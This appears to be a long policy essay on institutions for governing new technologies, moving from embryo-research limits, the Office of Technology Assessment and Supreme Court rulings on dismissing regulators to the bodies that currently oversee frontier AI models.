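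Hurlbut agrees that scientists would probably learn a great deal from longer experiments, but denies that this justifies removing an ethical boundary. He points out that society forbids some experiments on people even when they would produce valuable knowledge and the subject consents. This argument is most persuasive to people who already think an embryo deserves some of the same protection as a person.

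Smajdor's sharper objection is that the public heard about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain from it and who, in her view, exaggerated the promise of embryonic stem cells in the past. The Cambridge board heard eminent scientists on both sides, and a public consultation on embryos needs sceptics of the same standing. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who supports the extension, agrees that the choice is an ethical one for society, not a scientific one. Parliament would have to change the Act, and whether it will is unclear.

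### Both models in the debate over AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers, company leaders and others to Asilomar. Participants adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of those who voted. These include strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, and cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thousands of people later signed the principles.

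The 2017 meeting was also held at Asilomar, but it lacked most of what had made the first one effective. Berg's group had named specific experiments and precautions, and within sixteen months of the first meeting the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. The AI principles were general, and no funder enforced them. In March 2023 the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, and no leading company did so. Berg had warned in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

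Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, prefers the British example. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. She cites Warnock's committee as evidence that people with very different values can agree on firm limits for a new technology, and that clear limits can help research by earning public trust. The British record supports her on both points, although the committee's seven dissenters and the 1985 vote show that the British effort nearly failed.

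The comparison with AI is imperfect. In the 1980s embryo research was a small field, mostly in hospitals and universities, and Britain could regulate it without worrying much about what other countries did. Embryos also develop on a fairly regular timetable, so an embryo's age in days is a good guide to its stage of development. The closest AI equivalent of the 14-day rule is a limit on the computation used to train a model. An inspector can measure that too, but as methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous abilities from less computation, so Parliament or the regulator would have to keep revising the limit.

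## The Office of Technology Assessment and expert advice for Congress

Mary Warnock's committee spent two years working out the choices before Britain's Parliament voted on embryo research. In the 1960s the United States Congress usually voted on technical programmes without that kind of help. Most government scientists worked for the president, and the experts who testified about a programme were often the people who would run it. In 1972 Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it funded until 1995.

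### Why Congress wanted its own experts

Members of Congress had complained for a decade about their sources of expert advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). In the 1972 debate Representative Charles Mosher said the agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

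In 1969 a panel of White House advisers under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop supporting the development of a supersonic airliner. The Nixon administration kept the report secret while it asked Congress for more money for the project. It released the report in 1971 after a lawsuit, when Congress had already ended the funding.

The idea of technology assessment came from people worried about environmental damage. But Kunkle (1995) concludes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress mainly wanted advice from outside the executive branch.

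### How the office worked

A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House every two years. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and could also make requests on behalf of their committee's senior minority member. The Board could also order a study, and the director could propose one.

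*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how OTA produced a full report. Staff appointed a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders from science, industry, trade unions and consumer groups, which usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 other people might review a draft. The panel did not have to reach agreement and could not veto anything, because OTA alone was responsible for the report. A full report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000.

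OTA's reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of different options without recommending one, so members of both parties could use the same report. In 23 years OTA issued about 750 publications, including many shorter papers. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, when it employed about 190 people.

### Ashton Carter's paper

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would study ways of shooting missiles down, including from space. OTA expected Congress to ask about the program, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked for the office, to study it. When he was about halfway through, a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish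 his findings in time for a hearing in April 1984.

Carter examined lasers and other beam weapons that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based missiles, and its largest, the SS-18, burned for about five minutes. If all 1,400 had been launched at once and burned that long, a defence would have had to destroy nearly five a second. But Pentagon studies had found that a missile could finish burning in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. If all the missiles had burned that quickly, the defence would have had to destroy more than 23 a second.

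Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, noted that the Soviet Union could build such countermeasures with existing technology, but nobody could yet build the defence. He judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He left open whether a partial defence would be worth having, and complained that the programme's goal had never been clear.

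In June the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers, who told him by telephone to let it stand. The reviewers were Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official.

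Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence only about Townes. He could have made the better objection that the other two had ties to Carter or OTA. Carter's introduction thanks Kent for his help, and Perry became chair of OTA's advisory council at around this time, according to an OTA annual report. The reviewers were well qualified, but Gibbons could have found more independent ones.

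The critics also had grounds to object to OTA's procedure. Carter had seen secret work on an X-ray laser. According to Warner, an Army official warned OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and OTA published it two weeks later without consulting them. The Board never reviewed the paper, because its rules required approval only for full reports. Carter's fee was $29,700, and the director needed the Board's consent only for fees of $30,000 or more. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Board member, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate whether OTA had revealed secrets.

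Carter's opponents later conceded much of his central finding, though. In 1987 the head of the missile-defence programme told OTA that the programme had never aimed for a leakproof shield against an unrestrained Soviet threat. Carter had assessed whether the hope that Reagan's speech raised in the public was realistic, while the Pentagon was defending a more modest plan. Choosing which of the two to assess was a judgement about what mattered, and that choice largely determined the conclusion.

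### The two full studies

The Board ordered a full assessment in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper appeared. Senator Ted Stevens, the Board's Republican vice-chairman, feared that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking up such a partisan subject.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) set out to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. Its outside panel of 21 included Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had attacked Carter's paper, along with executives from three companies that built missiles or spacecraft. Both sides could quote the report. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'* reported its finding that a defence, combined with a change in how the United States deployed its missiles, could protect a substantial fraction of them from a first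 strike. But Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, used the same report to question the 26-billion-dollar programme.

Congress then passed a law requiring a third study of whether the system could work, survive an attack and run on reliable software. OTA delivered a secret version in August 1987. The Pentagon did not clear a public version until the following spring, and it refused to release the last three chapters, which covered how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA's *SDI* (1988) protested in its preface that the secrecy hid nothing the Soviet Union did not already know, and that it "stifles rational public debate" in the United States.

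The study's best-known finding was about software: OTA thought there was a significant probability that a missile defence would suffer a "catastrophic failure", defined as losing at least 90 per cent of its performance, the first time it was used in a nuclear war. Telephone networks had become dependable only after years of use and repair, but a missile defence could not be fully tested before such a war. The programme's officials replied that the military had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without complete testing. OTA printed their reply and gave Congress five options, from building whatever was available soon to returning to the smaller research effort from before Reagan's speech.

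Shuger gave OTA too much credit when he suggested, in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*, that it might already have stopped the programme. Congress was already granting less money than Reagan asked for, and the programme outlived the Soviet Union. The studies gave members of Congress a technical judgement from people who did not work for the Pentagon, as Bartlett and Mosher had wanted. In 1988, however, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

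### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who managed the legislative budget in the House, said that OTA had done a good job but duplicated the work of other agencies. The House voted to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions. The Senate Appropriations Committee replied that the merger would harm the service, and the final law ended OTA's funding without transferring its functions. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

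Many people blamed OTA's closure on its slowness. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived after members had decided. The complaint was fair for fast-moving bills, but less so for missile defence, where the big decisions were years away and the Pentagon caused much of the delay. OTA had not become slower by 1995, and Congress had raised its budget for two decades while hearing the same complaint.

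The charge of duplication looks even weaker in hindsight. If other bodies had been doing the same work, we would expect them to have continued it after OTA closed. Packard named the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal programmes, as one of the replacements. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about as many as OTA had completed in a single year. The National Academies also advise Congress, but they usually try to agree on a recommendation, and many members of Congress wanted to compare options themselves.

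Republicans had suspected OTA of bias since the 1970s, when Representative Marjorie Holt left its Board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. The missile-defence quarrel confirmed the suspicion for some. Still, OTA survived six years of a Republican Senate in the 1980s, and in 1995 the conservative Henry Hyde supported a plan to save most of it by cutting 50 jobs and a third of its budget. Distrust made OTA easier to close, but does not explain why Congress waited until 1995.

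Party leaders' wish to make a visible cut best explains the timing of OTA's closure. OTA took only about 14 dollars of every million the government spent in 1995, so closing it barely reduced the deficit, but party leaders could say they had abolished a whole agency. They also cut Congress's own staff. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites figures showing that since 1985 House committees had lost half their employees and GAO 41 per cent.

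The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered an explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) for why Congress cut OTA rather than another agency. An adviser to the president serves one person and gains by supporting his policies. OTA served rival parties and many committees, any of which could turn against it, so it survived by staying neutral. Because it was neutral, no party or interest group depended on it to win arguments, and few members would fight for it when the cuts came, even though many thought well of it.

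OTA's neutrality was probably less dangerous to it than Congress's ability to do without its reports, especially since it worked mainly for committees and most members had little to do with it. The Congressional Budget Office also avoids recommending policies, and it has angered both parties, but Congress needs its cost estimates to pass a budget. Members could pass any law without reading an OTA report.

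### What replaced it

Congress began to rebuild some of this expertise inside GAO in 2002. In 2019 GAO created a separate science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The team has since studied generative AI, and its technology assessments list policy options much as OTA's did. But the team answers to the head of GAO rather than to a board of legislators.

Several European parliaments copied the American office in the 1980s and changed the design:

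| Office | Who directs it | Who does the work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | Twelve legislators, split evenly by party and chamber | Staff and contractors, with outside panels | Closed in 1995 |
| GAO science team, United States | The head of GAO | GAO's analysts | Enlarged since 2019 |
| OPECST, France | 18 deputies and 18 senators | The legislators themselves, advised by scientists | Running since 1983 |
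| POST, Britain | MPs, peers and outside experts | A small staff and visiting researchers, who write mostly short briefings | Running since 1989 |
| TAB, Germany | A committee of the Bundestag | A research institute under contract | Running since 1990 |
| Danish Board of Technology | An independent board | Staff, often with panels of lay citizens | Lost its state funding in 2011 |

France's arrangement is the most direct answer to Bimber's problem, because legislators who have written a report have a reason to defend it. Britain's briefings are cheap and quick, which protects the office from two of the complaints against OTA. Critics also faulted OTA for rarely consulting ordinary citizens, but the Danish board was famous for consulting them and still lost its funding, so public participation does not guarantee survival. These cases are too few to prove that any one design works. European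 governments also usually control a majority in parliament, so their legislators have less need than members of Congress for experts to use against the executive.

### Congress and AI in late 2026

Congress again depends on outsiders for expert advice. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, and the heads of the largest AI companies were prominent at the first. Bartlett had complained sixty years earlier about a similar reliance on experts with a stake in the outcome, though in 2023 those experts came from industry. The need for expertise has also grown since *Loper Bright*, which leaves more of the detail to legislators and courts.

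Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and several senators want new congressional bodies to deal with AI. In September Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, proposed something similar in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen.

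Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, and he also wants to re-establish OTA. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that Schumer's spokesperson cited months of work with the incoming committee chairs but did not endorse a new body. At that point, 16 senators backed Schumer, six backed Van Hollen, and most had not declared.

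Senate committee chairs have good reason to resist a new committee on AI, since AI affects the work of every standing committee. When the House set up a select committee on global warming in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the energy committee, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The House gave the new committee no power to write bills, and Republicans abolished it four years later. Hickenlooper says his proposed committee would complement existing ones, which may reassure their chairs but would also leave it weaker.

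A powerful committee can become an advocate for the industry it oversees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write bills, and its members knew the subject well, but they championed nuclear power and pushed the regulator to hurry. A committee on AI could likewise come to see itself as the industry's sponsor. It would also still need permanent staff to check what witnesses told it.

Reviving OTA would be legally simple, because Congress never repealed the 1972 law. Congress would need to fund the office and appoint a new Board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Others would prefer a new design, and the Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) discusses a successor called the Technology Assessment Service.

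Under the old law, the Board can subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so a revived office would not have to rely on what AI companies chose to share. This power could matter more for AI than it did for missiles. Working quickly enough would be harder. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so a two-year study would describe systems that nobody used any more. The office would have to publish shorter papers more often, although a short paper published without the Board's review caused OTA the most trouble in 1984.

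## The Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Reserve and the power to dismiss regulators

Congress could close the Office of Technology Assessment because it was a congressional agency. Congress has less control over regulators, because the president appoints their heads and can usually dismiss them. From 1887 Congress tried to limit this power by creating independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for stated causes. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for one commission, on grounds that threaten it at most of the others. The same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

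### The independent commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has the standard design. It has five members, no more than three of them from the same party. They serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a president normally fills about three seats in a four-year term (4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9) and may wait years for a majority he has chosen. The 1914 statute let the president dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

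Congress copied this wording from the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. The commission's independence from the president did not make the railways fear it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised the head of a railway not to try to have the commission abolished. He wrote that it satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

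President Franklin Roosevelt challenged FTC commissioners' protection from removal in 1933. William Humphrey, a Republican commissioner with ties to the timber industry, had accused the agency of spreading socialist propaganda. Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

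The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, a case about a postmaster, it had held that presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. The Court now reasoned that this rule did not apply to the FTC because the commission was not really executive. The commission filled in the details of laws for Congress and helped courts to decide cases, work the justices called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

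The Brownlow Committee, appointed by Roosevelt, objected in 1937 that the commissions were "irresponsible agencies". Voters could elect a president to carry out a policy, but he could not make a dozen separate bodies follow it. The committee wanted to move the commissions' policy work into ordinary departments and have independent members only judge individual cases. Congress refused, and the next year created another commission to regulate the airlines.

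### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, as this commission soon became known, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it did not admit a single new major airline. It had no power over airlines that stayed within one state, however, and California and Texas were large enough to support a few. The state authorities gave these airlines much more freedom, which allowed a fairly direct comparison. A Senate inquiry under Edward Kennedy collected these fares in the mid-1970s:

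| Route | Miles | Fare | Under the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | $18.75 | No |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | $38.89 | Yes |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | $23.15, or $13.89 at nights and weekends | No |
| Chicago–St Louis | 258 | $29.63 | Yes |

The big airlines replied that California had good weather and heavy traffic. The investigators thought this explained little of the gap in fares. Airlines that flew only within one state put more seats in each aircraft and filled more of them. Airlines regulated by the board could not compete on price, so they offered better meals and more frequent flights, many of them half empty. This used up much of the extra revenue, so the airlines gained less from high fares than from the board's refusal to admit new airlines.

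President Carter changed the Civil Aeronautics Board without having to dismiss anyone. In 1977 he appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, as its chairman. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes the following year, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Removal protection did not prevent capture here, but there is little reason to think it caused it. Presidents had chosen every member of the board, and Congress had told the board to promote air transport as well as regulate it, much as it later told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power. A board that the president could dismiss at will would have worked under the same statute and heard from the same airlines.

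### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ruled for her. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

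Chief Justice John Roberts began his majority opinion with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and cannot be responsible for subordinates he is unable to dismiss. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it debated how the heads of the first departments could be removed. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, recently winning a judgment of $2.5 billion against Amazon. Roberts counted all of this as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

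He also denied that independence had ever taken politics out of regulation. He argued that commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss tend to defer to Congress instead, and that voters cannot tell whom to blame. He supported this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and dissented in the case.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She pointed out that more than a dozen presidents had accepted such commissions, and that no clause in the Constitution gives the president an unlimited power to dismiss. Presidents could also steer the FTC without that power, by choosing its chair, influencing its budget and dismissing members who did the job badly. She thought stability and impartiality were also constitutional values, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them against accountability.

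Her most practical argument was that the rest of the design depends on removal protection. A president can defeat the party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and long terms mean little if he can end them early. When the Court ruled, the five-seat FTC had two members left.

Roberts's argument about blame is strongest for decisions that voters notice. Few people vote for president based on how the FTC handled one merger, so a president who used the agency to help a friend or punish a critic would run little electoral risk.

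Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about what would follow. He argued that Congress had given the commissions wide powers to make rules and judge cases, quite possibly because it thought the president would not control them. Now that he does, a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a new rule from a second and then a prosecution by a third. Congress granted these powers by simple majorities but cannot easily take them back, because the president can veto a bill to remove them and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

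Gorsuch wants the courts to respond by enforcing stricter limits on delegation. Those limits would seriously hinder a regulator of frontier models, because it would need some freedom to decide what counts as dangerous.

His history is less convincing because he treats Woodrow Wilson and James Landis as if they shared a single plan to insulate experts from politics. Landis did want that, but in his 1887 essay Wilson placed trained officials under a chief who answered to public opinion, which is fairly close to what the majority now requires.

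The decision covers only the FTC, but its reasoning seems to apply to any commission that makes rules, judges cases or sues, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trump had also dismissed a member of that commission, Christopher Hanson. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes similar dismissals of Democrats at agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

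The Supreme Court left open the position of judges in specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. It also repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information for Congress. An accident investigator that can only make recommendations, like the National Transportation Safety Board, might use this distinction to defend its independence. But Justice Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to come under the president's control.

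### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, has seven governors who serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to dismiss one until August 2025. That month, the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Trump called for her resignation less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, and five days later he told her she was dismissed.

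In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Court held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and that a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet this standard. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Although the case concerned only an interim order, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats it as a ruling that the protection against removal without cause is constitutional.

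Roberts justified the exception mainly by history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816, and private shareholders chose all or most of their directors. Alexander Hamilton, who promoted the first of these banks, feared that even a suspicion of political control would destroy confidence in it. The Fed keeps some of this arrangement. Private banks own its twelve regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. The Fed also sets its own budget.

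Justice Clarence Thomas was the only member of the Court to call the Fed's protection unconstitutional. He answered that the early banks had no government power over anyone else, whereas the Fed's governors regulate the banking industry. Sotomayor supported the result in Cook's case, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why only monetary policy deserved such protection.

Both objections have force. The Fed can seek penalties of up to a million dollars a day, which looks like executive power by the test the Court applied to the FTC. The justices may also have had the financial markets in mind, since Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause economic turmoil. The risk of turmoil is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not explain why the Fed's power is different in kind from the FTC's.

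Congress probably could not protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the Fed. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to extend its approval to new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy".

Cook may still lose her job. Roberts had cited a "committee of inquiry" that President Taft set up to consider dismissing two officials as an example of more process than the law requires. By November 2026 the White House had a committee of the same name for Cook, and both sides had asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook declined to appear before the committee, and her lawyers called the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is due on 14 December.

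### Does an independent central bank lower inflation?

The main economic argument for independence is that politicians who control interest rates have a reason to break their promises of low inflation. Suppose employers and unions agree wages for the year on the expectation that prices will rise by 2 per cent. The central bank then cuts interest rates before an election, and prices rise by 5 per cent. Wages now buy about 3 per cent less than the unions had planned, so firms hire more people and the government gets a boom. The next year everyone expects 5 per cent and sets wages to match, which leaves the country with higher inflation and no extra jobs. A central banker who does not face election has less reason to start this process.

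In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared inflation, growth and unemployment in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least. Independence had no clear link to growth or unemployment.

Sixteen countries are too few to show what caused the difference. Adam Posen argued that a financial industry opposed to inflation can produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that central bank independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries.

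A central bank's legal independence can also be a misleading guide to its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found in 1992 that how often the governor was replaced predicted inflation in developing countries, while the bank's legal independence did not. More recently, Turkey's President Erdoğan dismissed three governors in under two years, starting in 2019, and pressed for low interest rates while prices were rising. Official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022, far above that of most countries facing the same jump in energy prices.

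Protection from dismissal does not guarantee that regulators will resist political pressure either. Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman in the early 1970s, could not be fired over a policy disagreement, yet he kept monetary policy loose before the 1972 election while President Nixon pressed him to do so. Central bank independence probably reduces inflation, but by less than the 1993 comparison suggests.

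Some critics object on democratic grounds, because interest rates affect who loses a job and whose savings shrink. Congress asked the Fed for both maximum employment and stable prices, and when these conflict, the Fed decides which matters more. The usual answer to the critics, that Congress sets the goals and the Fed only chooses the means, is therefore not quite true.

The Fed accounts for its decisions in several ways. Its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. It announces each interest-rate decision with the members' votes, normally publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases full transcripts after about five years. Congress's auditors can examine much of its work, though not its deliberations on monetary policy. Anyone can compare inflation with the Fed's 2 per cent target, as many critics did when inflation passed 9 per cent in 2022. An AI regulator would have no monthly figure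 like the inflation rate to show whether it was doing its job.

### The vaccine advisers

Expert advisers usually have far less protection from dismissal than a governor of the Fed. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, for example, recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. Its votes have unusually large effects for an advisory committee. Once the government adopts its recommendations, most private insurers must cover those vaccines, and a federal programme uses the committee's votes to decide which vaccines to provide free to children.

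On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Two days later he named eight replacements. He said the old committee was full of conflicts of interest, but researchers who checked its disclosures that summer found that about 5 per cent of members had reported a conflict in 2024, down from 43 per cent in 2000. The members had fixed terms, but no statute prevented Kennedy from ending them early.

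In December 2025 the new committee stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The next month the government shortened the list of vaccines it recommended for all children, without a committee vote.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's members, the new committee's votes and the shortened list. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balance. The ruling was preliminary and did not bring back the 17 former members. It suggests that the law gives advisers little protection from dismissal but may prevent a minister from replacing them with a one-sided committee.

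In June 2025, the Supreme Court clarified the position of some other advisers in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, which concerned a panel whose recommendations on preventive care bind insurers. Although the statute calls the panel's members independent, six justices held that the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations, and that this control made their appointment constitutional. If Congress gives expert advice legal force, the Constitution may therefore require a political official to control the experts.

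### What could still protect an AI regulator

Presidents have always been able to dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration, yet the agency still built a reputation for refusing drug companies. Some people have proposed an AI office in the Department of Commerce, whose head the president could also dismiss. An AI regulator could therefore work without legal protection against its head's dismissal, but it would depend more on other safeguards.

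A duty to publish reasons is the most secure of these. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. If a president ordered an AI regulator to approve a dangerous model, the regulator would still have to justify the approval with evidence, and a court could set it aside. The duty is weaker when a regulator does nothing, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A president could therefore protect a favoured company by having the regulator take no action against it.

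Senate confirmation is equally secure for the most senior officials, because the Constitution requires it, but it controls only who gets the job. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in July 2025, and the White House dismissed her the next month. She testified that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new vaccine committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied this. Presidents can also use acting heads, who don't need confirmation, as at the FDA.

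Congress could go further and require a minimum number of members, or a vote from the minority party, before a commission acts. Such a rule could stop a president from using the commission, but it would also help a president who wanted it to do nothing. Trump's dismissal of one member in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board, which handles union disputes, unable to decide cases for most of the year.

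Staff protections are much less certain. Civil service law still prevents managers from dismissing most career officials without a reason, and an 1886 precedent supports protection for some junior officers. But in 2026 the administration moved tens of thousands of positions into a category that lacks the usual safeguards. Sotomayor warned that the majority's reasoning could eventually extend to ordinary civil servants, and the government's lawyer did not rule this out. Engineers who test AI models might be safer from dismissal if they had no say over policy, but nobody knows which jobs the courts will protect.

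Fixed funding protects a regulator from Congress better than from the president. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed without an annual vote in Congress. The following year Trump's acting head of the bureau requested no money for one quarter, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

A president cannot dismiss state officials, so a state AI regulator would be safe from this threat. Governors and state legislators could still interfere with it, and Congress can override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

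Congress can also keep its own experts, since the majority in *Slaughter* accepted that it may create independent agencies to assist it. Such a body could study AI models and question companies, but it could not license a model or fine a developer, because those are executive powers. Congress would also have to be careful about who appoints the body's head. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whom presidents appoint, and then Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office within the library and had just released a report on the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Perlmutter sued to keep her post. The director of the Office of Technology Assessment was less exposed to presidential dismissal, because a board of legislators appointed the director.

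## The bodies that oversee advanced AI

As of December 2026, an AI company can release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without any public body's approval. Several bodies test models or collect reports, and some can punish a developer after release. They differ widely in what they can demand and in who can overrule them.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre (CAISSI) | California's frontier AI law |
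|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The EU's AI Act of 2024 | No statute; part of a ministry | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | A state statute, in force since January 2026 |
| Staff and money | More than 125 staff in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Existing state offices |
| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | None; developers send in reports |
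| Power to compel | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market | None | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |
| Who can overrule it | The European Commission's leaders and the EU's courts | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary and the White House | State courts, the state legislature and Congress |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

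The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can make the developer reduce it, or restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge any of these measures in the EU's courts.

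Two outside groups advise the office, both appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Advisory Forum includes companies, civil society and academics, with permanent seats for EU agencies such as the cybersecurity agency. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts focus on general-purpose models.

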